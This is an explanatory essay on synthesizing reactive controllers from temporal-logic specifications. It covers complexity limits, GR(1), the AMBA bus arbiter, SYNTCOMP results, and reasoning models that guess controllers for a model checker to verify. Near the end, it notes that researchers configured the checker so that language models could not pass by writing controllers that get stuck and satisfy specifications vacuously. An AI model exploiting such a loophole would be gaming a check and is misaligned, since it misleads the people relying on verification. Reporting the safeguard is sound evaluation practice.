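For ten-bit codes, the door controller has about 10³⁰⁸ states, yet an engineer could build it from 1,024 bits of memory, one for each code. A three-line program switches on a code's bit when there is a visit with that code, and looks up the bit when the guard asks about it. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe therefore argue in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) that counting states is a biased measure of a controller's size. Their example is an n-bit counter, which has 2ⁿ states but a very short program.

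Some controllers must be large, however one measures their size. To tell 2^(2ᵏ) sets apart, any implementation needs at least 2ᵏ bits of memory, which is about 137 gigabytes for 40-bit codes. The same bound applies to controllers designed by hand. Vardi uses this to defend synthesis, since a specification whose smallest controller is huge is impractical to implement by either method.

Finding a controller is different, because a lucky guess can avoid the computation. If somebody proposes a controller for the two-client arbiter, a model checker can translate the negation of the specification into a nondeterministic automaton and look for a counterexample, which is a run of the controller that this automaton accepts. The automaton can stay nondeterministic because the model checker searches for a complete run together with choices of the automaton that fit it, and nothing has to act on those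 choices before the run is complete. The check therefore needs no determinization and avoids the second exponential. With a two-state controller and an automaton of 1,000 states, the model checker has only 2,000 combinations of states to explore.

Finding the controller by trial and error takes much longer. In each step, the arbiter's clients can send four combinations of requests, and the arbiter can answer with four combinations of grants. A controller with five states has 20 pairs of state and input. For each pair, it must fix one of five next states and one of four outputs, which gives 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, candidates. A model checker could quickly reject any one of them, but there are too many to check one by one.

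Model checking for LTL is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is provably smaller than 2EXPTIME. The gap is partly due to the size of the controllers, and it closes if a small controller is certain to exist. A computer can then check all small programs one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. This search may still take exponential time, but not doubly exponential time. Good guesses could shorten it further, and language models are the obvious candidates for making them. The proposals for guaranteed-safe AI depend on a controller being easier to check than to find.

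Fearnley and colleagues studied whether small programs always exist for CTL, a relative of LTL that describes branching futures and whose synthesis takes singly exponential time. They showed that every CTL specification that can be met has a program of polynomial size, including its memory, if and only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. One direction follows from the search just described. If small programs always existed, the search would solve CTL synthesis using only polynomial memory. CTL synthesis is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so the two classes would then be equal. Few researchers believe they are equal, so some CTL specifications probably have only large programs.

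Proving that some specifications need large programs would require proving that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, which is extremely difficult. Fearnley and colleagues take this difficulty as a sign that specifications likely to arise in practice have small programs. That inference is weak, because the difficulty of proving that something exists is poor evidence that it is rare. A better reason for the same conclusion is that engineers usually specify things they could imagine building. Even a small program may be slow, since it can take exponentially many steps to compute a single output. Whether small and fast programs always exist for CTL depends on another open question in complexity theory.

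### When the controller can't see everything

The discussion so far assumes that the controller observes every input. But a robot can't see behind walls, and a policy in the guaranteed-safe AI framework receives only observations, which may not reveal the whole state of the world. A controller with partial observation must act the same way after any two histories that give it the same observations.

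This can make a specification unrealizable. In the 2025 lecture *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)*, Dimitrova adds a rule that the arbiter may grant a client the bus only if that client has an open request. An arbiter that can't see r2 can't meet this specification, because any grant to client 2 might come without a request, and never granting it the bus might leave it waiting forever. Without the new rule, an arbiter can meet the specification by alternating grants, without seeing any requests.

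Even when a controller exists, it may have to track every state the system could currently be in. The standard method replaces each position of the game with a set of positions that the controller can't tell apart. A system with 20 states can have about a million such sets, and one with 40 states about a trillion. Walukiewicz describes this effect for problems where an engineer supplies a model of the machine to be controlled. For simple safety rules and full observation, the controller is never larger than the model combined with the specification, and one can compute it in polynomial time. If the controller can't observe some events, it can be exponentially larger.

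Finkbeiner reports that synthesis from LTL formulas stays in 2EXPTIME even when the controller cannot observe every input. Determinization already has to track sets of possibilities, and the same sets can also account for the hidden inputs. Partial observation therefore adds little to the worst case for LTL, which is already doubly exponential, but it adds much more computation in cases that would otherwise be easy.

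### Several controllers with separate information

Many systems consist of several controllers, each with its own inputs. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) proved that synthesis for such systems is undecidable in general, even with only two controllers that don't communicate. This means that no algorithm, however slow, can take an arrangement of controllers and a specification and always determine correctly whether suitable programs exist.

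Hidden information causes this, and Muscholl (2017), in *Logic in Computer Science*, gives a short example. Two controllers run in step with each other, but each sees only its own start signal. After the signal, a controller writes a row of 1s and stops. The specification has three rules:

- A controller that starts at step 0 writes no 1s.
- If both start at the same step, they write equally many.
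- If the second controller starts exactly one step after the first, it writes one more than the first.

A finite automaton can check these rules, because it only has to compare when the two rows begin and end. But neither controller can observe when the other starts, so each must satisfy every rule that might apply. If the second controller starts at step 1, it has to write one 1, in case the first started at step 0. The first controller must then also write one 1 when it starts at step 1, in case both started together. By the same reasoning, each must write two 1s if it starts at step 2, and n 1s if it starts at step n. Both controllers therefore have to count without limit, which is impossible with finite memory. Büchi and Landweber proved that finite memory is always enough for a single controller that sees all the inputs.

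*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) uses the same trick to force the two controllers to carry out any computation. After its start signal, each controller must write out a Turing machine's computation stage by stage. The specification only compares what the two are writing at the same time. If one is a stage ahead of the other, it must still be exactly one stage ahead after both have written their next stage. Since neither controller can observe how far along the other is, both have to compute every stage correctly. The specification also requires both to keep returning to the machine's halting symbol, so programs with finite memory can meet it if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

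Finkbeiner and Schewe also showed that the problem is undecidable exactly when the arrangement contains an "information fork", meaning two controllers each receive information from the environment that the other can't deduce. A pipeline, in which each controller passes signals to the next, has no fork because later controllers receive no information from the environment that earlier ones lack. One-way rings are decidable for the same reason. A two-way ring is decidable with four controllers and undecidable with five.

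A fork can be removed by letting one of two separate controllers also see the other's input, or by fixing the program of one of them in advance. Muscholl similarly notes that when one controller sends messages to two others, adding information to the messages would make the problem decidable. But even without forks, the amount of computation is prohibitive. The algorithm eliminates the controllers one at a time, starting with the best informed, and each elimination can add another exponential. For a long pipeline, this brings back the tower of exponentials that LTL had removed.

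None of this affects checking, because several finite controllers together form one finite system, which a model checker can handle in the usual way. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler point out that one can therefore still list all combinations of finite programs and check each. If no solution exists, this search runs forever, as Büchi's early search for a single controller did. It is also slow, since a controller with s states has on the order of 2^(s²) possible sets of transitions, which is about 10³⁰ for ten states.

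### How much do worst-case bounds matter?

The "standard critique" of synthesis, as Vardi calls it, is that its 2EXPTIME complexity makes it impractical. He answers that worst-case analysis is pessimistic. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve huge instances of an NP-complete problem, and model checkers handle PSPACE-complete problems. The tool Mona even solves problems from the logic that Stockmeyer considered hopeless. Vardi thinks synthesis needs algorithms that become impractical only on hard instances.

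The door example partly supports this reply. For short codes, the controller is a small piece of memory and a three-line program, even though its number of states is doubly exponential. Specifications that encode Turing machines are also unlike anything an engineer would write. The reply applies to undecidability too. For instance, Finkbeiner and Schewe expect automated construction to remain useful in software maintenance, because most components keep their existing programs and the few that change are unlikely to form a fork.

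Unlike a solution to SAT or any other NP-complete problem, which is always short, a controller may be too large to write down, and better search doesn't help with that. The classical procedure can also take a lot of computation when a small controller exists, because it builds the deterministic automaton before it looks for any controller. Vardi named determinization and solving parity games as difficulties in practice as well as in theory. Researchers tried to avoid determinization by restricting the formulas, as in the GR(1) fragment, or by searching only for small controllers, as in bounded synthesis.

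Researchers may have been too pessimistic about Safra's construction. According to Khalimov, they commonly believed that it was hard to implement and led to impractical algorithms. But in 2017 the ltlsynt tool, which used the construction, performed very well at SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools.

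## How far did restricted logics and better algorithms get?

Determinization takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to track every path a nondeterministic automaton could take. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a form of specification that never needs this step because the designer writes each part deterministically. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes the method in full and applies it to an arbiter for a commercial bus standard.

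### What fits into GR(1)

A GR(1) specification contains conditions on the first step, safety rules that relate each step to the next, and a single liveness condition of this form:

- (GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn)

GF p means that p holds infinitely often. Each p and q is a condition on the current values of the variables, without temporal operators. The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees. If the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the controller must do the same for every q.

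The two-client arbiter fits this form after some rewriting. The rule G (r1 → F g1) is not of the form GF q, but the designer can add a variable w1 that stays on while client 1 has an unanswered request. The arbiter then answers every request from client 1 exactly if w1 is off infinitely often. The assumption that a client eventually stops requesting the bus once it holds it becomes GF ¬(g1 ∧ r1), because a client that keeps requesting also keeps the bus. The whole liveness condition is:

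- (GF ¬(g1 ∧ r1) ∧ GF ¬(g2 ∧ r2)) → (GF ¬w1 ∧ GF ¬w2)

The variable w1 serves the same purpose as the two-state tracker that Finkbeiner used for the same rule. Designers can add a tracker for any property that holds exactly when a deterministic automaton returns to a good state infinitely often. According to Bloem and colleagues, such properties cover many of the hardware specifications they met in a European research project.

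Some simple requirements don't fit GR(1). Ehlers and Khalimov (2024), in *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, give the example of a robot that must eventually enter a stable zone and stay there. A deterministic tracker would have to recognize when the robot enters the zone for the last time, which can't be known at that moment. GR(1) also can't give each guarantee its own assumption. "If client 1 requests infinitely often, it gets the bus infinitely often, and likewise for client 2" consists of two implications, and GR(1) allows only one. With one implication, a single client that never releases the bus frees the arbiter from its liveness guarantees to every client, and a controller may even be able to cause such a failure.

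If even one requirement falls outside the GR(1) form, the GR(1) algorithm can't be used, and the designer has to switch to a much slower tool for full LTL. Ehlers and Khalimov developed an algorithm that accepts any LTL liveness condition but stays fast if most of the specification is in GR(1) form. They found it roughly ten times faster than the standard route through parity games. However, it only determines who wins the game and doesn't yet produce a controller.

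### Three nested loops

The positions of a GR(1) game are the possible assignments of values to the variables. The algorithm from the first section needed two nested loops to make one condition true infinitely often. GR(1) needs a third because the controller may also wait for the environment.

The outer loop keeps a set Z of positions from which the controller might still win, initially all of them. For the first guarantee, q1, the middle loop collects positions from which the controller can make progress. It starts with those from which the controller can make q1 true and remain in Z, then repeatedly adds those from which it can force a move into the collection. The inner loop adds positions from which the controller can wait while one particular assumption, say p2, stays false. Either the wait ends and the controller makes progress, or p2 stays false forever and the controller does not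 have to meet its guarantees.

The algorithm does the same for q2 and all the other guarantees. It removes from Z every position that failed for at least one of them and repeats the process until Z stops shrinking. The specification is realizable if the controller can start in Z whatever the first inputs are. The controller then pursues q1 until it is true, moves on to q2, and returns to q1 after the last guarantee. Apart from the variables, it only has to store which guarantee it is pursuing.

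With m assumptions, n guarantees and N positions, this takes at most on the order of m × n × N² applications of the control predecessor, which finds all positions from which the controller can force a move into a given set. Each application handles a whole set of positions at once. Tools store these sets as binary decision diagrams, which represent yes-or-no functions compactly. For example, the diagram for the set of all positions without a double grant needs only two decision nodes, one for g1 and one for g2, however many other variables there are.

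N grows exponentially with the number of variables, because v yes-or-no variables have 2ᵛ possible assignments. The two-client arbiter has six variables (r, g and w for each client) and 64 positions. With ten clients, it has 30 variables, about a billion positions and a bound of about 10²⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take more than 3,000 years. The loops usually finish long before they reach the bound, but this isn't guaranteed. GR(1) synthesis is polynomial in the number of positions and singly exponential in the number of variables, whereas synthesis from LTL is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

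The door with k-bit codes shows that GR(1) moves the other exponential into the specification. A short LTL formula describes the door, but in GR(1) the designer has to supply the memory, with one variable for every possible code. Ten-bit codes need 1,024 variables, which have the same 10³⁰⁸ assignments as before. The restriction helps because engineers rarely want such a controller, and when they do, they can see the blowup in the length of their own specification.

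### The AMBA bus arbiter

The chip designer ARM publishes a standard called AMBA for connecting the parts of a chip. One of its buses, the AHB, links up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, with up to 16 "slaves", such as memories. Masters start transfers, slaves respond, and an arbiter decides which master may use the bus. A master can request a locked access, which the arbiter must not interrupt, and can send several pieces of data in a burst.

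Bloem and colleagues translated the English-language standard into four assumptions and eleven guarantees. The first assumption is that no master blocks the bus forever. A master that has locked the bus for a burst of unspecified length could do this by leaving its request on, which the standard forbids. In LTL the assumption is a short formula using "eventually". To fit it into GR(1), they wrote a tracker with three states, one of which means the master still has to release the bus, and assumed that the tracker is outside this state infinitely often. For bursts of four transfers, no other access may start until the slave has signalled "ready" four times, and encoding this rule took a tracker with six states.

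They also had to make decisions that the standard leaves open. The standard has no rule for how the arbiter should choose between masters, and without one the arbiter would not have to serve anyone. They added a fairness guarantee that each master infinitely often either owns the bus or isn't requesting it. They also added three signals that are not in the standard, which mark when an access starts, when the arbiter decides and whether the next access will be locked. For simplicity, they left out bursts of 8 and 16 transfers and the option for a slave to split a transfer and finish it later.

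ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the specification. Bloem and colleagues took this as a sign that people without training in formal methods can read it. They considered the specification much shorter and easier to change than a hand-written design, and doubted that they could have made it complete and consistent without the synthesis tool. A mistake usually showed up at once, because the specification became unrealizable or the arbiter did something absurd, but finding the cause was hard.

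Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The reported results do not include the 16 masters that the standard allows. Deciding whether a controller exists took a small fraction of this time. The tool spent most of the total time constructing the strategy, and in particular reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small.

The circuits were less impressive. For one master, the generated arbiter was about as large as a hand-written one. The hand-written design hardly grew as masters were added, but at ten masters the generated one was about a hundred times larger. One likely reason for the difference is that a person writes the same logic for every master, while the tool worked out each output separately from a diagram of all winning moves. The generated arbiter was also too complicated for an engineer to modify, but it worked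 correctly with hand-written masters and slaves. It served the masters in rotation, as one would expect from a controller that pursues its guarantees in turn.

The way the specification was written greatly affected performance. One extra variable, which records whether the current master is requesting the bus, considerably increased the number of masters the tool could handle without adding to what the arbiter had to do. Other researchers later rewrote the specification and synthesized it more efficiently. Part of the speedup over LTL tools therefore came from people who knew the algorithm and wrote the specification to suit it.

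The case study first appeared in 2007. In 2017, *Temporal Stream Logic* (Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues) still called it one of the largest published successes of reactive synthesis.

### Searching for small controllers

Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner proposed in 2007, allows all of LTL and restricts the controller's size instead. The algorithm limits the controller's number of states, describes a correct controller of that size as constraints, and passes these to a constraint solver. If the solver finds no solution, the algorithm raises the limit and tries again.

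The first arbiter must never make a double grant and must eventually answer every request. A controller with one state has no memory, so it always answers the same requests with the same grants. None of the 256 such controllers works, because if both clients request the bus forever, the arbiter makes the same choice forever and at least one client starves. With two states, there are about 17 million candidates, including one that works by alternating grants. When the solver finds a faulty part, it can discard every candidate that shares it, so it doesn't need to try them one by one.

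The constraints must also ensure that a candidate is correct on infinite runs. As in model checking, the algorithm translates the negation of the specification into a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the bad runs. The automaton accepts a run if it can pass through certain "alarm" states infinitely often while reading it. The solver must assign a number to every reachable combination of controller state and automaton state so that the number never falls from one step to the next and rises whenever the automaton enters an alarm state. If a loop contained an alarm state, the number would have to be higher after one trip around the loop than before it, which is impossible. A solution therefore contains both a controller and a proof that it is correct, and the algorithm finds it without determinizing the automaton.

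Another version limits the number of alarms rather than the number of controller states. The controller loses as soon as the count exceeds the limit, so the problem becomes a game with only a safety rule. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (Ehlers, 2011) describes two early tools that work this way, Acacia and Unbeast.

If the specification is unrealizable, raising the limit never produces a controller. In theory, the algorithm can stop at some limit and conclude that none exists, but for the version that counts alarms, that limit is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The tools therefore search in parallel for a winning strategy for the environment. Büchi and Landweber's theorem guarantees that either the system or the environment has a winning strategy with finite memory, so one of the searches eventually succeeds.

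According to Ehlers and Khalimov, bounded synthesis works well whenever small bounds are enough. But a search by number of states would never reach the door controller for six-bit codes, even though its program has only three lines. Bounded synthesis also extends to several controllers with separate information, since fixing the size of each leaves only finitely many combinations to search. In 2011, Bloem and colleagues wrote that the bounded approaches were still "very restricted" in the size of system they could handle.

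### Leaving the data out

Real controllers also process data. Finkbeiner and colleagues tried to synthesize a controller for a car in a racing simulator and failed with every existing tool. The car switches between only a few behaviours, such as steering through a bend or changing gear, so its control logic is about as complex as the AMBA arbiter's. But the controller has to read more than 20 sensors. Encoding 20 readings with eight bits each would give 160 variables, with about 10⁴⁸ possible assignments.

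Temporal Stream Logic (TSL) extends LTL with two kinds of statement about data. A predicate is a yes-or-no test of a value, such as whether music is playing. An update, written [y ← f x], applies a function f to x and stores the result in y. The synthesis algorithm treats functions and predicates as black boxes that someone else programs. It searches for a controller that chooses the right updates at the right times, whatever the functions compute.

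One TSL example is a music player for Android phones that must pause the music when the user leaves the app and resume it when the user comes back. Suppose the designer then decides that music should resume only if it was playing when the user left. In hand-written code, the programmer must add a variable and set and read it in several places, and forgetting one of them is a common mistake. In TSL, the designer changes one line of the specification, and the tool works out what the app has to store.

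However, synthesis from TSL is undecidable. If the controller applies the same test to the same value twice, it must get the same result. Since a program can keep computing new values, there may be no limit to the number of earlier results that matter, and Finkbeiner and colleagues used this to encode a known undecidable problem. Their algorithm first ignores the consistency requirement and runs bounded synthesis, letting the environment choose each test result freely. A controller that wins even against this environment is correct. If the environment wins, the algorithm checks whether it did so by giving inconsistent results. If so, the algorithm adds a rule against that inconsistency and tries again. Otherwise, it raises the limit on the controller's size. The algorithm may never terminate, but it produced both the music player and a driving controller for the simulator.

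The guarantee covers only the order and timing of the updates. If the function that measures the distance to the edge of the road is wrong, the car may leave the road although its controller satisfies the specification. TSL also can't solve the toy battery problem unless the designer adds the necessary facts about arithmetic as assumptions. The rule that the charge must never fall below one unit depends on what addition and subtraction do, and TSL treats them as arbitrary functions. This limitation matters for guaranteed-safe AI because much of the safety argument is about quantities.

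Later work reintroduces the data. In *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas*, Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2025) approximate games with infinitely many positions by games that use only true-or-false variables. They solve the approximate game, and refine it if the environment's winning strategy would not work in the original. The hardest part is proving that a repeated action, such as counting down from an unknown number, eventually reaches its goal. This problem is undecidable too.

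### Building only part of the game

The leading tools for full LTL now again use the classical procedure of translating the formula into a deterministic automaton and solving a parity game. New translations produce much smaller automata than Safra's construction and label every state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied. A tool can compute a state's successors from its label, so it can build a small part of the game, check whether one player can already win within it, and extend it only if necessary. For example, once the tool finds a winning reply for the arbiter to a request, it doesn't need to build the states that would follow the other replies.

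The tool Strix dominated SYNTCOMP's LTL tracks with this approach from 2018 until its developers stopped competing in 2023. Its successor, *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025), uses machine learning to guess from the labels which moves are likely to win, and explores those first. A wrong guess slows the tool down but can't produce a wrong controller, because an exact algorithm still solves the part of the game the tool has built.

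### What SYNTCOMP measures

SYNTCOMP has taken place every year since 2014. The first two competitions used only safety specifications, and the organizers added an LTL track in 2016. Three tools entered it (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2016). In 2025 the LTL collection had 1,586 specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory per specification. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of them, or 82%, and SemML solved 1,295.

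That two-problem difference is weak evidence about the algorithms. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) report in *SemML 2.0* that some of the new problems triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix, and that ltlsynt had not changed since 2024. They ran four tools on 1,585 of the 2025 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Tool | Realizability decided | Circuit produced, or none shown to exist |
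|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| SemML, first version | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

All four tools solved 924 of the problems in under ten seconds, and 128 went unsolved, so the comparison depends on the remaining 533. On problems that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 was on average at least 2.5 times as fast as each of the others.

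Counting solved problems makes progress look slower than it is. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the problems are the same specification with a different number of clients. One specification, a detector that signals when all its clients have finished, appears in ten sizes, the largest with 27 clients. A much faster algorithm may solve only one or two more problems in such a family. When Bloem and colleagues went from ten to twelve AMBA masters, for example, the time rose by a factor of 14.

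For the same reason, the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Schmitt and colleagues extracted 57 general specifications from the families they identified. The percentage solved also depends on how many sizes of each problem contributors submitted. If a contributor had submitted versions of the detector only up to 10 clients, or all the way up to 100, the score would have been different with the same tools.

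The source of the test problems is another reason for caution. In 2011, Ehlers found only four publicly available tools for synthesis from temporal logic, each with a different input language or different rules. Their developers mostly tested them on examples they had written themselves, many of them arbiters and traffic lights, and also rewrote each other's examples. The AMBA specification had been prepared so carefully for GR(1) that developers of other tools did not use it in that form. Ehlers warned that with so few examples, researchers could easily tune a tool to the test problems.

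SYNTCOMP removed part of this problem by running all tools on the same files and the same machines. Ehlers had opposed a common format, arguing that it would steer research toward whatever the format suits. As a precaution, SemML's developers trained its machine-learning component only on artificial formulas. But tool builders wrote much of the collection, and it isn't a random sample of the problems engineers have. They may have chosen problems that suit their methods, or included unusually hard ones to expose a rival's weakness, so it isn't clear which way the selection distorts the results. The figures are good evidence that tools have improved on a fixed set of problems, but they don't show that a tool would solve 82% or 89% of the specifications an engineer might bring to it.

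SYNTCOMP also scores the size of the circuits. A tool gets two points for matching the smallest known solution and one point for a circuit ten times as large. SemML 2.0 averages 1.82 points, or circuits about one and a half times the size of the best. In the comparison by Křetínský and colleagues, "best" means the best of the four tools, so a circuit could get full marks and still be a hundred times larger than one an engineer would design, as the AMBA arbiter was. Since LTL specifications contain only yes-or-no signals, neither score measures progress on the sensor readings that the tools could not handle in the racing simulator, or on the continuous world models that Dalrymple wants to use.

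## Have reasoning models removed the computational obstacle?

Conventional synthesis tools calculate a controller from its specification. A reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, can instead guess a controller, and a model checker then checks the guess against the specification. With this method, Schmitt and colleagues solved more SYNTCOMP problems in *Natural Synthesis* than any conventional tool has. Reasoning models have therefore removed much of the obstacle for specifications whose controllers are short and feasible to check. The obstacle remains for other specifications, and checking is now often the slowest step.

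### Guess, check and repair

The model receives a specification in SYNTCOMP's input format and writes a controller in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. If the specification seems unrealizable, the model instead writes a winning strategy for the environment. For the arbiter whose clients may keep the bus forever, this strategy would be a module that switches on both requests and never switches them off. The model checker then has ten minutes to prove that the module works on every run or to find a counterexample. Any counterexample goes back to the model with an instruction to repair the module.

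One of the problems is the detector that signals when all its clients have finished, in this case 27. The paper's Verilog solution keeps one bit of memory per client, sets it when that client finishes, and clears all the bits after signalling. The code is under 20 lines long, although 27 bits have 134 million possible combinations of values. With 10 clients, only the numbers in the code would change. The hand-written AMBA arbiter hardly grew with the number of masters for the same reason.

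On the 1,586 problems from SYNTCOMP 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt, 1,449 after one round of feedback and 1,467 after two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 at the first attempt and 1,355 with feedback. The competition's winner, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297. GPT-5.5's first-attempt solutions were 640 controllers and 752 environment strategies for unrealizable problems. The competition doesn't require such strategies, so the model had to supply more evidence on those problems than the conventional tools did.

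The advantage was larger on big problems. Schmitt and colleagues compared results on the largest version of each of the 57 specifications that appear in several sizes. The two best tools in the competition each solved 19, while GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41 over three runs.

The paper does not compare the models with SemML 2.0, which Křetínský and colleagues had published a month earlier. SemML 2.0 solved 1,375 problems from a nearly identical set. Measured against that result, GPT-5.5's lead falls from 95 problems to 17 at the first attempt, and from 170 to 92 after feedback. A gap of 17 could easily depend on the time limit.

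GPT-5.5 needs its written reasoning to do this. Schmitt and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted how many problems the model solved without feedback.

| Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Solved, of 1,586 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

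The first thousand tokens of reasoning added 788 problems to the total solved, and the last fifteen hundred added 14. More reasoning of the same kind would probably solve few of the remaining problems.

### Why GPT-5 did much worse

Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 433 SYNTCOMP problems marked as realizable and gave GPT-5 one attempt at each. It solved 229, while ltlsynt solved 396. (A table in *Natural Synthesis* gives GPT-5's score as 229 of 1,586, which makes it look much worse than it was.)

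| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning |
| Problems | 433, all realizable | 1,586, realizable or not |
| Output language | AIGER or SMV | Verilog |
| Feedback | None | Up to two counterexamples |
| Time for checking | What was left of ten minutes after the model answered | Ten minutes |
| Solved | 53% | 88%, rising to 92% with feedback |

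Neither feedback nor the amount of reasoning explains much of the difference. GPT-5.5 solved 88% of the problems without feedback. At the medium setting it solved 81% with an average of 3,450 reasoning tokens, whereas GPT-5 produced an average of 8,930 output tokens per problem. Egolf and colleagues capped the output at 16,384 tokens, and GPT-5 hit the cap on 72 problems, but solving all 72 would have raised its score to only 70%. The restriction to realizable problems should have helped GPT-5, because it never had to work out whether to write a controller or an environment strategy.

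The output language clearly mattered. AIGER describes a circuit as a numbered list of AND gates, while SMV, the model checker's own input language, is closer to a program. GPT-5 solved 150 problems in AIGER and 229 in SMV, and answers with syntax errors fell from 145 to 51. Verilog may have helped further, because it is a common language and a model has probably seen many examples of it, but GPT-5.5 is also a better model. These two effects are hard to separate because nobody has reported running GPT-5 with Verilog on these problems.

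Egolf and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on three other kinds of synthesis, where it roughly matched the conventional tools. GPT-5 solved 143 of 148 problems that ask for a function meeting a logical condition, while the conventional tool solved 137. It completed 136 of 171 partly written network protocols, while the conventional tool completed 140. Both solved 41 of 42 problems about recursive programs. GPT-5's weakness was therefore specific to reactive synthesis, and perhaps partly to the formats it had to answer in.

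### Unequal computers and familiar problems

A fair speed comparison would give ltlsynt and the language models the same computing power. Egolf and colleagues considered this impossible, since language models don't run effectively on ordinary processors and OpenAI doesn't disclose its hardware. They ran ltlsynt on four processor cores, where it took an average of 4.6 seconds per solved problem. GPT-5 took 107 seconds on much more powerful machines and cost about nine cents per problem. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 needs about four minutes for a challenging problem, and the 1,586 first attempts used about 11 million reasoning tokens. None of these figures includes training the models.

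More computing power would help the conventional tools, but probably not much on the larger problems. Synthesis took Bloem and colleagues 14 times as long for twelve AMBA masters as for ten, so a computer ten times as fast would have let them add fewer than two masters in the same time. On small problems, a conventional tool gives the same answer as a reasoning model sooner and costs almost nothing to run. Egolf and colleagues suggest running both methods in parallel, since each solved some problems that the other could not.

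Another concern is that the models may have seen the problems in training. The SYNTCOMP collection is public, and arbiters are a standard textbook example. Schmitt and colleagues removed the comments, descriptions and titles from the specifications, but a model could still recognize a formula it had seen before. Descriptive signal names may also have remained, as in the paper's example, where the detector's output is still called "allFinished". *Natural Synthesis* contains no test on newly written specifications to check whether the models relied on memory.

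The result with reasoning switched off is some evidence against simple recall. If GPT-5.5 had memorized finished controllers, it should have produced more than 123 of them without reasoning. But it might have remembered the idea behind a design and needed reasoning to adapt it to the specification. The controllers are correct either way, because the model checker proved each one correct. An engineer would also need to know how well the method does on an unpublished specification, and it may do worse there if GPT-5.5 saw these problems in training.

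### The lower bounds still hold

Pnueli and Rosner's theorem describes how the computation grows over all LTL formulas, so no score on a fixed collection can contradict it. Guessing works well on this collection because people designed many of its problems with a solution in mind, so a short program often exists.

For the door with k-bit codes, a reasoning model could presumably write the three-line program for any code length, but the program would still have to be checked. For 40-bit codes, it declares about a trillion bits of memory, and the software that turns Verilog into a circuit would have to lay out all of them before the model checker could start. For the formulas in the hardness proof, even writing the program is hard, because the controller has to make the right choices in an exponentially large computation.

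A failed guess also leaves the problem unsettled. For 119 problems, GPT-5.5 still had neither a controller nor an environment strategy that passed the check after two rounds of feedback. A conventional tool would settle each of them with enough time and memory, but in practice it may run out of either.

### The cost moves to the checker

Checking is easier than synthesis in theory, but even a short program can be hard to check, because a program with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ states. For the 27-client detector, the checker must rule out a violation from each of the 134 million states that can occur.

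The checker that Schmitt and colleagues used looks for a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and excludes all violations, instead of going through the states one at a time. If a simple condition like this exists, the proof can be quick however many states there are. Otherwise the check may not finish. To make checking easier, they split each specification and checked the guarantees separately. Even so, a significant fraction of their problems stayed unsolved because the checker ran out of time. Some of those circuits may have been correct, so the published scores are a lower bound on what the models can write.

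Egolf and colleagues had the same difficulty. The checker timed out on 41 of GPT-5's controllers, and timed out again when they reran it with a new ten-minute limit. It also timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's circuits, but they counted those as solved because ltlsynt's algorithm guarantees correct output. A language model has no such guarantee, so its unchecked controllers may be wrong.

The checker also has to reject controllers that meet the specification only by getting stuck. An LTL formula describes infinite runs, and a controller that gets stuck has no infinite runs, so it satisfies every formula vacuously. Egolf and colleagues set an option in the model checker that requires every state to have a next state, to stop the reasoning models from passing this way.

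### One design for any number of clients

The detector's Verilog code works for 27 clients, and replacing 27 with a parameter n gives a design for any number of clients. Finding such a design is called parameterized synthesis. The problem is undecidable in general, and Schmitt and colleagues knew of no existing tool mature enough to compare with. They asked the models for general designs for the 57 specifications, tested each design at individual sizes, and gave the model any counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 35 on average without this feedback, and 38 with it. GPT-5.5 solved about 36 either way.

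This is only slightly below what the same models achieved when they had to handle just the largest size of each problem. A general design is also far more useful, because an engineer can adapt it to a new size by changing one number. With a conventional tool, the engineer has to repeat the whole synthesis for every new size, and the computation required grows rapidly.

But "solved" means less in this experiment, because checking a parameterized design is undecidable too, and Schmitt and colleagues tested sizes only up to the largest in the SYNTCOMP collection. Suppose a model writes an arbiter that serves its clients in turn and stores the current client's number in five bits. The arbiter passes every test with up to 32 clients. With 33, the counter returns to the first client before it reaches the last, so the last client never gets the bus. Passing every test therefore doesn't prove that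 a design is correct for every n, although a failed test still proves it wrong. These results are the kind of testing evidence that proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to replace with guarantees.

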